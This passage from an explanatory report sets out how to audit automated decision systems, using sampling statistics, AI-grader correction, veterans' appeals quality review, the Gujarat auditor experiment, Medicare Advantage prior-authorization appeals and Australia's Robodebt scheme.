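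Reading 1,000 claims takes 250 hours, less than 1% of the reviewers' time for the year. The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula, so 1,000 cases would give an almost equally precise estimate for a system that made 100 million decisions. Halving the margin of error, however, takes four times as many cases.

Auditors must draw the sample at random from a complete list of decisions. If an office is allowed to replace a missing file with one that is easier to find, the results apply only to claims with well-kept files.

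### When reviewers find nothing wrong

If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* such decisions are all correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

*chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Setting this chance to 95% and solving for *n* gives the number of cases that reviewers need to read:

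| True error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding an error | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 750 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7,490 |

The same reasoning shows how much a clean audit should reassure the agency. Suppose reviewers read *n* cases and find no errors. The highest error rate *p* still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

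Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to estimate the highest plausible rate of side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the benefits agency checks 300 cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 100,000 wrong decisions a year. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

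*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. The same caution applies to audits. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong decisions they read, 300 clean cases put the upper limit at 2%. If they notice only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the limit is about 7%. An agency needs to know what share of errors its auditors catch to interpret a clean audit, and it can measure this by planting errors.

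### Small groups and rare disasters

A sample large enough for all claims together may contain very few from a particular group. Suppose 1% of the agency's claims, or 100,000 a year, are made on paper. A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about 30 paper claims. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, so if all 30 decisions were correct, the error rate for paper claims could still be as high as 10%.

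To get 300 paper claims in a simple random sample, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 cases, which would take 7,500 hours. Reading 300 cases drawn directly from the paper claims would take 75 hours. This second method is stratified sampling, in which an auditor divides the cases into groups, called strata, and takes a random sample from each. The agency could also use stratified sampling to make sure reviewers read enough grants as well as denials, since people rarely complain about money they should not have received.

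Auditors need to weight each stratum's results by its share of all decisions before combining them. Suppose one office decides 900,000 claims and gets 4% wrong, while another decides 100,000 and gets 10% wrong. If reviewers read 300 claims from each office and average the two error rates, they will get about 7%. The true combined rate is 4.6%, because the larger office decides nine times as many claims.

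The Government Accountability Office found that the Veterans Benefits Administration, which decides American veterans' initial claims, sampled the same number of claims from every regional office and failed to adjust its estimates for the offices' different workloads. The benefits agency also reviewed over 5,000 more claims than it needed for the precision it wanted, about 39% too many, which used staff time that could have gone to other checks.

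Random sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, even when the sample is large. Suppose the benefits system wrongly records 100 living claimants as dead each year and stops all their payments. If the reviewers spent their entire year on a random sample of 128,000 claims, each of these errors would have a 1.28% chance of being selected. The chance of including at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0128)¹⁰⁰, or about 72%, and on average reviewers would see only one or two of the 100. The agency would find many more of these errors by searching its logs for every claim the system closed because of a death and checking those claims.

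### Selecting cases by risk

Auditors often review the decisions they think are most likely to be wrong. Suppose 5% of all the agency's decisions are wrong, but a risk model picks out 200,000 claims with an error rate of 20%. Reviewers who read 4,000 of these claims would find about 800 errors, compared with about 200 in a random sample of the same size. Selecting by risk is clearly better if the aim is to correct as many decisions as possible.

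But the 20% figure doesn't measure errors in the other 9.8 million claims. If the agency makes 500,000 errors in total, 460,000 of them are among the claims that the risk model did not select. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) used simulations to show that estimates can be biased when the chance of an audit is related to what the auditors are measuring. Financial auditors create this problem when they examine the largest companies by default.

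The US Internal Revenue Service separates two kinds of audit for this reason. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), it audits a stratified random sample of taxpayers to estimate unpaid tax and discover new kinds of non-compliance. It excludes its other, operational audits from that estimate. It also trains its risk model on the random audits. A model trained only on cases it had selected would keep learning about the errors it already targeted. In the benefits agency, such a model would have no basis for flagging denials of claimants with landlords' letters after a software update, because those denials had never been a problem before.

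An agency can also combine the two approaches if it gives every claim some chance of selection and records that chance. Suppose reviewers read 4,000 of the 200,000 high-risk claims and 4,000 of the other 9.8 million. Each reviewed high-risk claim represents 50 claims, and each of the other reviewed claims represents 2,450. If reviewers find 800 errors among the high-risk claims and 188 among the rest, the estimated total number of errors is (800 × 50) + (188 × 2,450), or about 500,000.

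This correction is impossible without knowing each case's chance of being audited. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) describes this problem in Italy, where researchers estimating unpaid value-added tax cannot work out that chance for each firm because the tax authority keeps its selection criteria confidential.

### Tracking errors over time

A single audit cannot show drift, because the agency needs an earlier result to compare it with. Suppose the error rate was 2% last quarter and the agency wants to know if it has risen to 3%. If reviewers check 300 cases each quarter, they would expect to find six errors and then nine, a difference that chance could easily produce.

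Statisticians usually plan such a comparison so that it has a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. They call the second figure the power of the test. The number of cases needed in each period is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires auditing roughly 3,800 cases per period. Doing this every quarter would take 3,800 hours a year, or 12% of the reviewers' time. Doing it every month would take 36%. More frequent comparisons also produce more false alarms. With twelve independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46%, so the agency should repeat the audit before it acts on a small rise.

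Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the fault with landlords' letters raised the agency's error rate from 4.7% to 5%, reviewers would need about 80,000 cases from before the update and another 80,000 from after it, which is more than they can read in a year. Recording the cause of each error would work far better. A sample of 3,800 cases would contain no wrongly rejected letters before the update and about 11 after it, and reviewers would be unlikely to miss 11 errors of a kind that nobody had seen before.

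The measured error rate can also change because reviewers apply a different standard. New staff may be stricter, or managers may tell everyone to look harder, which probably explains why improper payments seemed to rise in the years when Congress held hearings about them. The agency can check for this by mixing some old cases into each new audit without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers now find errors in cases that passed a year ago, stricter review accounts for at least part of the rise.

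### Correcting an AI grader

Reviewers can read at most 128,000 claims a year, but a language model could grade all 10 million decisions. However, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that AI graders make systematic mistakes. A grader that regularly flags correct decisions will overstate the error rate however many cases it reads.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a way to combine a large number of machine verdicts with a small number of reliable ones. In the benefits agency it would work as follows:

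1. The AI grader reads all 10 million decisions and flags 8.3% as wrong.
2. Reviewers examine a random sample of 2,000 decisions without seeing the grader's verdicts. They find that 110, or 5.5%, are wrong.
3. The agency looks up the grader's verdicts on the same 2,000 decisions. The grader flagged 176 of them, or 8.8%, so it overcounted by 3.3 percentage points.
4. The agency subtracts 3.3 points from the grader's overall figure of 8.3% and gets an estimate of 5.0%.

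The result differs from the reviewers' own 5.5% because the grader flagged a slightly higher share of cases in the sample than it did overall. This suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher share of bad decisions, and the correction allows for that. Survey statisticians have long used a similar method called the difference estimator.

The agency's gain depends on how closely the grader agrees with the reviewers. The table shows results from Chen and colleagues' formulas for hypothetical graders that each catch 90% of wrong decisions. In every case, 5% of all decisions are wrong and reviewers check 2,000 decisions. With the reviewers' verdicts alone, the margin of error would be 0.96 percentage points.

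| Correct decisions that the grader wrongly flags | Margin with the simple correction | Margin with the tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.43 points | 0.42 points |
| 4% | 0.90 points | 0.70 points |
| 10% | 1.33 points | 0.83 points |

With the best of these graders, 2,000 human verdicts are worth as much as about 10,000 would be without a grader. With the worst, the simple correction gives a less precise result than ignoring the grader altogether. The tuned correction avoids this by giving the grader less weight when it agrees less with the reviewers:

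*estimate = reviewers' rate + λ × (grader's rate on all cases − grader's rate on the checked cases)*

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 removes the grader's influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased, and that with a suitable λ the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human verdicts alone.

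An older correction, common in medical statistics, estimates how often the grader catches wrong decisions and how often it passes correct ones, then uses those rates and the share of decisions the grader flagged to estimate the share that were wrong. Using this correction, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that adding an AI grader improves on human verdicts alone in some conditions but not others. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older correction in large samples.

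All of these methods still require random human checks. If reviewers checked only the cases the grader flagged, they would never learn how many errors it missed. AI graders may also perform better on some groups of cases than others, and a single correction for all claims can hide these differences. The benefits agency's grader, for example, might flag too many paper claims and too few online ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses this problem with separate corrections for different parts of the data.

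The correction also applies only to the total. In the example, the grader flags 830,000 decisions although only about 500,000 are wrong, and the agency still doesn't know which flags are right. Because the method treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, the corrected estimate also misses any kind of error that they fail to recognise.

### An accuracy rate that reassured Congress

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from American veterans who were denied disability or other benefits, audited its decisions at random for many years. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) found that the audits did not improve the decisions the auditors read.

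The Board randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review" by full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. A veteran who disagreed with the final decision could appeal to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which could reverse the decision or send it back to the Board (a "remand").

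Random selection made this a natural experiment. The reviewed and unreviewed drafts were alike at the start, so if review improved decisions, fewer of the reviewed ones should have led to appeals and remands. Ho and colleagues compared nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found no appreciable difference in appeal or remand rates. The estimates were precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

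The comparison leaves one possible benefit untested. Judges knew that the attorneys might read any of their drafts, which may have made them more careful with all of them. That extra care would have improved reviewed and unreviewed decisions equally, so the comparison would not detect it.

The Board also used the reviews to calculate an accuracy rate, which it reported to Congress as between 91% and 95%. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Ho and David Marcus give two reasons to distrust that rate. The attorneys found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. And when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of them.

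The three-quarters figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because veterans and their lawyers tend to appeal the decisions they think are wrong. The Board has pointed out that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If the court sends back 80% of those, it sends back only about 6% of all decisions, which would be consistent with 94% accuracy if every unappealed decision were correct. Selection cannot explain the one-sixth figure, though, because the attorneys and the court judged the same decisions, and the attorneys applied a much more lenient standard.

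Quality reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had a reason to be lenient, since every error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board showed to Congress. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the quality review programme to mollify Congress "with the appearance of accuracy". David Ames, who had been in charge of quality review at the Board, described in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* a growing suspicion that "our work was not benefiting veterans".

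An accuracy rate means little without a definition of an error. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (August 2002) concluded that the Board of Veterans' Appeals understated its accuracy.

*VA Disability Benefits* (2023), GAO's November testimony to a House subcommittee, describes an audit with a sensible sample design. Each month the Board of Veterans' Appeals selected about 137 cases from its older appeals system and 164 from the newer one, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points each month and 1.5 over a year. In fiscal year 2022, the reviewing attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the newer system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. GAO projected that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that system's 23,529 decisions contained an error, although judges may have corrected some of them before the Board sent them out.

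The problems lay in what happened around the sample:

- The attorneys counted only errors that they considered "undebatable", and most of the team and its chief had to agree on each one.
- One official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined.
- Judges could ignore the attorneys' corrections, and the Board did not record whether they did.
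- The Board had not systematically studied why errors occurred, even though three of the four most common kinds were the same for three years running.

Meanwhile, the court was sending back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, mostly because the Board had not adequately explained its reasoning. The Board objects that most of these remands come from agreements between the parties rather than rulings by a judge, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year.

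GAO made four recommendations. The Board rejected one, a study of whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, because it feared the study could threaten the judges' independence. By October 2024, the Board had reported that more than one official now calculated the accuracy rate and that judges had to reply in writing to each correction, but GAO still listed all four recommendations as open.

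### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Board's attorneys were assessing their own employer. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can change when auditors no longer depend on the organisation they audit. Factories there that are likely to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator and tested a different arrangement in 473 factories over two years.

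About half the factories kept the ordinary system. The rest had to accept four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

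Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke and dust particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

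Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the change in rules made the difference, rather than the honesty of particular firms. But the reform did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

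Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the changes support each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, those known for leniency would win business even if engineers repeated some of the readings. The researchers also found evidence, though not from a randomised comparison, that bonuses for accuracy helped.

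An organisation that hires a firm to audit its AI system, and can replace the firm next year, creates much the same conflict of interest. The government department above the benefits agency could instead assign the auditors, pay them a fixed fee, and have a second team re-examine a fifth of their cases. Judging whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit is less clear-cut than measuring smoke, so the two teams would sometimes disagree for good reasons. But if the auditors' mistakes nearly always favoured the agency, the department would have grounds to suspect them. The audits would also need consequences, as they did in Gujarat, where factories knew the regulator might act on a bad report.

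### Auditing what people understand

An audit of decisions can reveal a fault in a system, but someone still has to understand the system well enough to fix it. That understanding is becoming harder to achieve at AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors test the developers' understanding directly.

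In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Between them, they need to thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it, and to know the results well. They do not have to explain what happens inside the model beyond what researchers in the field generally know.

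Developers who fail an audit must stop developing the audited work, and any release that depends on it, until they can show that they understand it. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw earlier releases that the problem affects. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make developers check AI-written work more carefully. They cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify them and showed less automation bias.

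The proposed comprehension audits address a decline in human attention. In an analysis of leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. But they have not yet shown that comprehension audits reduce faults, and developers who can explain a change convincingly may still have missed an error in it.

The benefits agency could use the same idea after a software update by asking the responsible team to explain which kinds of evidence the system accepts and how they know. In Bodkin and colleagues' design, auditors pick work they consider important, so the share of audits that teams fail would not show how well they understand the rest of the work. Auditors could estimate this by also picking some work at random.

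## Complaint-triggered review

Auditors have to find errors themselves, but a claimant who was wrongly refused may already know what is wrong with the decision. Complaint-triggered review uses that knowledge and directs reviewers to decisions that somebody wants changed. However, many wrong decisions never lead to a complaint. The decisions people complain about also differ from the rest, so an organisation cannot treat them as a random sample.

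### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

Before a complaint can correct a wrong decision, the person harmed has to notice the decision, suspect that it is wrong, know where to complain and be able to afford the time or money. The complaint must then get a real review, meaning one that could change the result. For each step, take the share of people who pass it among those who passed all the earlier steps. Multiplying these shares gives the share of wrong decisions that complaints correct:

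*share corrected = notice × suspect × know × afford × real review*

The benefits agency wrongly denies 30,000 claimants a year because of the fault with landlords' letters. The percentages below are invented, but none is especially low.

| Step | Share who pass it | Claimants left |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a wrong denial | | 30,000 |
| Notices and understands the denial | 95% | 28,500 |
| Suspects an error | 50% | 14,250 |
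| Knows how to complain | 60% | 8,550 |
| Can afford to complain | 40% | 3,420 |
| Gets a real review, which corrects the error | 80% | 2,736 |

Complaints correct only about 9% of these errors, even though at least 40% of people get through each step. The agency sees only the 3,420 people who complained, 80% of whom won, so it might conclude that its appeals system works well.

Because the shares are multiplied together, the agency gains most by improving the weakest step. If every claimant noticed the denial, corrections would rise from 2,736 to 2,880. If everyone who knew how to complain could afford to, corrections would rise to 6,840.

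Averages also hide large differences between people. Suppose that among claimants who have an adviser, the shares completing each of the four steps to a complaint are 95%, 90%, 95% and 90%, so 73% of them complain. Among claimants who are ill and live alone, the shares are 80%, 30%, 40% and 20%, so fewer than 2% complain. If the fault hit 1,000 people in each group, the agency would receive about 730 complaints from the first group and 19 from the second. A manager who sent reviewers wherever complaints were most common would send them to the claimants with advisers, even though the fault hit both groups equally.

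The last step can fail even when someone answers every complaint. A reviewer who reruns the claim through the same system will get the same denial, and one who reads only the system's explanation will correctly learn that no lease is on file. To find the error, the reviewer has to examine the evidence and check it against the law.

### Half a million appeals

Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage, shows that there can be far fewer appeals than denials. The US government pays each insurer a fixed amount per person, so an insurer can make more money by refusing care. Insurers require prior authorization for many expensive treatments, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will pay for it.

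The health-policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' reports to the government in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The last three rows here follow from its percentages:

| Prior authorization in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Denials that people appealed (11.5%) | about 470,000 |
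| Appeals at least partly successful (80.7%) | about 380,000 |
| Denials that nobody appealed | about 3.6 million |

The 80.7% describes only the denials that people appealed. Nobody knows how appeals of the other 3.6 million denials would have ended, so the figure doesn't show that about 80% of all denials were wrong.

The figures do set limits. If none of the missing appeals would have succeeded, insurers would have overturned only the 380,000 denials they did overturn, or about 9% of the total. If all of them would have succeeded, the only denials to survive would be the 90,000 or so that insurers upheld, and the share overturned would be about 98%. With *a* for the share of denials appealed and *o* for the overturn rate:

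*lowest possible share = a × o = 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9%*

*highest possible share = 1 − a × (1 − o) = 1 − 0.115 × 0.193 ≈ 98%*

One could narrow the range by assuming that people appeal their strongest cases. Unfiled appeals would then have succeeded no more often than filed ones, which lowers the upper limit to about 81%. The assumption is plausible where doctors decide which denials to appeal, but less so where the sickest patients have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them.

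An overturned denial is not always an error. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. An insurer may also reverse a denial to protect its public quality rating, because a denial it upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a reversal there harms the rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to reverse the denials that people do appeal.

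### What the case files add

To learn how many denials were wrong, someone has to read a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and reported the results in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

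The sample included 247 eligible denials of prior authorization. Experts in Medicare's rules read every file, and a doctor examined those that depended on medical need. If the doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the reviewers could count the denial as wrong.

HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). Some insurers had applied stricter criteria than Medicare's. One refused a walker to a 76-year-old at risk of falling because the patient had received a cane within the previous five years, a limit not in Medicare's rules. Others asked for documents they already had and denied the request when the doctor did not resend them.

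The inspectors found that 13.3% of all denials were contrary to the coverage rules, and that 2.8% were both contrary to the rules and reversed by the insurer within three months. This suggests that insurers corrected only about one in five wrong denials in that time. Yet whenever a patient or doctor appealed a wrong denial in the sample, the insurer reversed it.

The audit also gives reason to doubt that every successful appeal exposes an error. KFF reports that people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so at least 6% of all denials were reversed. That is about twice the 2.8% that the audit found were wrong and quickly reversed. The two sources cover different periods and sets of insurers, but we would expect such a gap if many appeals succeeded because of new paperwork.

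If the 13.3% rate still held in 2024, about 545,000 of that year's denials were wrong, with a confidence interval of 365,000 to 790,000. The 13.3% rate is near the bottom of the 9% to 98% range, but the two measures differ because an appeal can succeed on evidence that was not in the original file. The rate, which dates from 2019, may also be out of date because a federal rule has since made clear that insurers cannot apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does.

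### Three kinds of care after hospital

HHS OIG published two more reports in June 2026, both on requests for care after a hospital stay and both covering 19 insurers in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. The last column is calculated the same way as before.

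| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials that could have been overturned if all had been appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

The ranges are still wide, but the rows show variation that a single overturn rate of about 80% for all services does not, with rates as low as 36% and as high as 95%. Individual insurers' overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation also varied, from 14% to 86%. A rate of 14% could mean that an insurer's denials were mostly sound, or that it dismissed good appeals.

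UnitedHealth accounts for much of the skilled nursing figure. It received 42% of those appeals and granted 99.7% of them, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Whatever the reason, the company defended almost none of the denials that people challenged. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators deal with any breakdowns in the initial reviews. KFF puts the average delay after an initial denial at five to six days, which patients usually spend in a hospital bed.

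The 2026 reports count decisions and appeals, and the inspectors acknowledge that they cannot tell from these data whether a particular denial was inappropriate. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from faulty paperwork. An audit of medical records that could test that claim is still under way. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024) estimates that the full series of reports will be finished in fiscal year 2028.

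Insurers have also started to publish figures on their own websites. For 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 67% cannot be compared directly with the 80.7% overturn rate for 2024, because the newer figures cover six insurers, leave out urgent requests and weight each insurer by enrolment. Insurers also do not have to publish the number of appeals, so readers cannot calculate limits like those in the table. An insurer that reports an overturn rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

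In the 2025 figures, insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in privately managed plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. Neither type of plan has the automatic independent review that Medicare Advantage has. According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of this review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more closely. If so, a high overturn rate can partly reflect a good appeals process.

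### How much of this was AI

Nobody outside the insurance companies knows how many of the 4.1 million denials involved AI. Insurers tell the government how many requests they received and what they decided, but not how they reached each decision. AI can help them sort requests and decide on coverage, "often without any human involvement in the process", according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials involving clinical questions.

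The evidence linking automation to denials is mostly circumstantial. Axios (2024) reported that Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee had obtained internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, and that the company's denial rates rose each year while it was introducing automated processes. The timing suggests a link, but the company may also have changed its policies in those years.

Some accusations are based on the overturn rate. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing from the Kansas legislature's research department, describes a class action filed against UnitedHealthcare in 2023 for allegedly overriding doctors' judgements and denying care to elderly patients. The plaintiffs claimed that an algorithm called nH Predict had an error rate of over 90%, because that share of appealed denials were reversed. They also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders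 appeal. If people appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of the time, the share of all denials that would be reversed if appealed could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.98%. UnitedHealth says the algorithm does not make coverage decisions.

UnitedHealth's own review, published in November 2026, found minor problems in how the company writes its medical policies but did not examine how staff or software apply them to patients' requests (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

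People and ordinary software both made mistakes in the 2019 case files. One insurer's claims system chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist and denied a $108 bill. The company noticed only after HHS OIG asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

### Errors that nobody complains about

Some errors, most commonly wrongful approvals, would produce no complaints even if complaining took no effort. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024, and no patient appeals an approval. If 1% of these approvals were mistaken, that would be about 487,000 errors, slightly more than the total number of appeals. Ban and Hill found the same absence of complaints about payment errors in legislators' contacts with agencies.

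Complaints from third parties can expose some wrongful approvals. A neighbour may report benefit fraud, and a competitor may object to a licence that an agency should have refused. But third parties rarely see the file, and some have a grudge. To find most wrongful approvals, an agency has to rely on random audits that include approvals as well as denials.

Other errors cost each person too little to be worth a complaint. Suppose a rounding fault underpays a million claimants by $2 a month. The total loss is $24 million a year, but each claimant loses only $24. For someone who values their time at $15 an hour, that isn't worth a two-hour appeal. An agency can find this kind of fault by recalculating payments from its logs, which needs no judgement and takes software very little time.

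Errors are hardest to detect when the people they harm never learn of the decision. An employer's software may rank an applicant 400th out of 500, and the applicant hears only that someone else got the job. A fraud model may move a family's claim into a slow queue, where the delay looks like ordinary bureaucracy. Doctors who expect a refusal may stop requesting a treatment, which leaves their patients with no denial to appeal. A notice can help the applicant and the family if it states that a system ranked the applicant or delayed the claim, and why. It cannot help patients whose doctors never requested the treatment, but an auditor could look for them by comparing how often similar patients receive it under insurers with different rules.

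### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can receive thousands of justified complaints, and lose appeals over them, without stopping the system that causes them. Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, used simple automated calculations rather than AI. It compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed had earned A$2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing while on benefits. Averaging turned this into A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so the person seemed to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The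 agency demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

People noticed because they received demands for money, and many suspected an error. By January 2017 the news was covering their stories widely, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman's report that April recommended clearer letters and better support but did not rule that averaging was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The social services department had received internal legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on averaging.

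Some people also got a real review. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided that an averaged income did not prove a debt. He ruled the same way in further cases that year, and other members reached similar conclusions. The agency accepted the rulings for the individuals concerned but kept using averaged incomes to claim debts from everyone else. It did not appeal to a higher level, where a decision would have been public and harder to ignore. The tribunal did not publish its first-level welfare decisions, so a person with an identical debt had no way to learn that someone else had won.

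The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. At the time, Deanna Amato's test case was about to succeed in the Federal Court. In 2021 the court said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The people who won their appeals had passed every step in the chain, but no one then had to ask whether a successful appeal applied to other cases. Each reversal corrected one decision and left the system as it was. The Robodebt Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions. An organisation can also require its staff to record the cause of every overturned decision, search for other decisions with the same cause and explain in writing if they leave those unchanged. That duty is best given to someone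 who does not have to defend the system's savings, which the government had included in its budget in Robodebt's case.

### Rights to contest a decision

Legal rights can strengthen parts of the complaint process. The GDPR's right to contest certain automated decisions is of little use to someone who cannot tell what went wrong. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people can also demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. Article 86 of the AI Act contains a similar right to an explanation for many high-risk systems.

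Medicare Advantage goes further by automatically referring appeals that the insurer rejects to an independent reviewer. Patients do not need to request this second review or know that the reviewer exists. But they must still make the first appeal, and almost nine in ten denials are never appealed.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies several of these ideas to online platforms, which make billions of decisions about users' posts, many of them automatically. A platform that removes a post, or makes it less visible, must generally tell the user and give reasons. Users could previously only guess when a post had been made less visible. For at least six months afterwards, users can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so some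 wrongful approvals can be challenged too.

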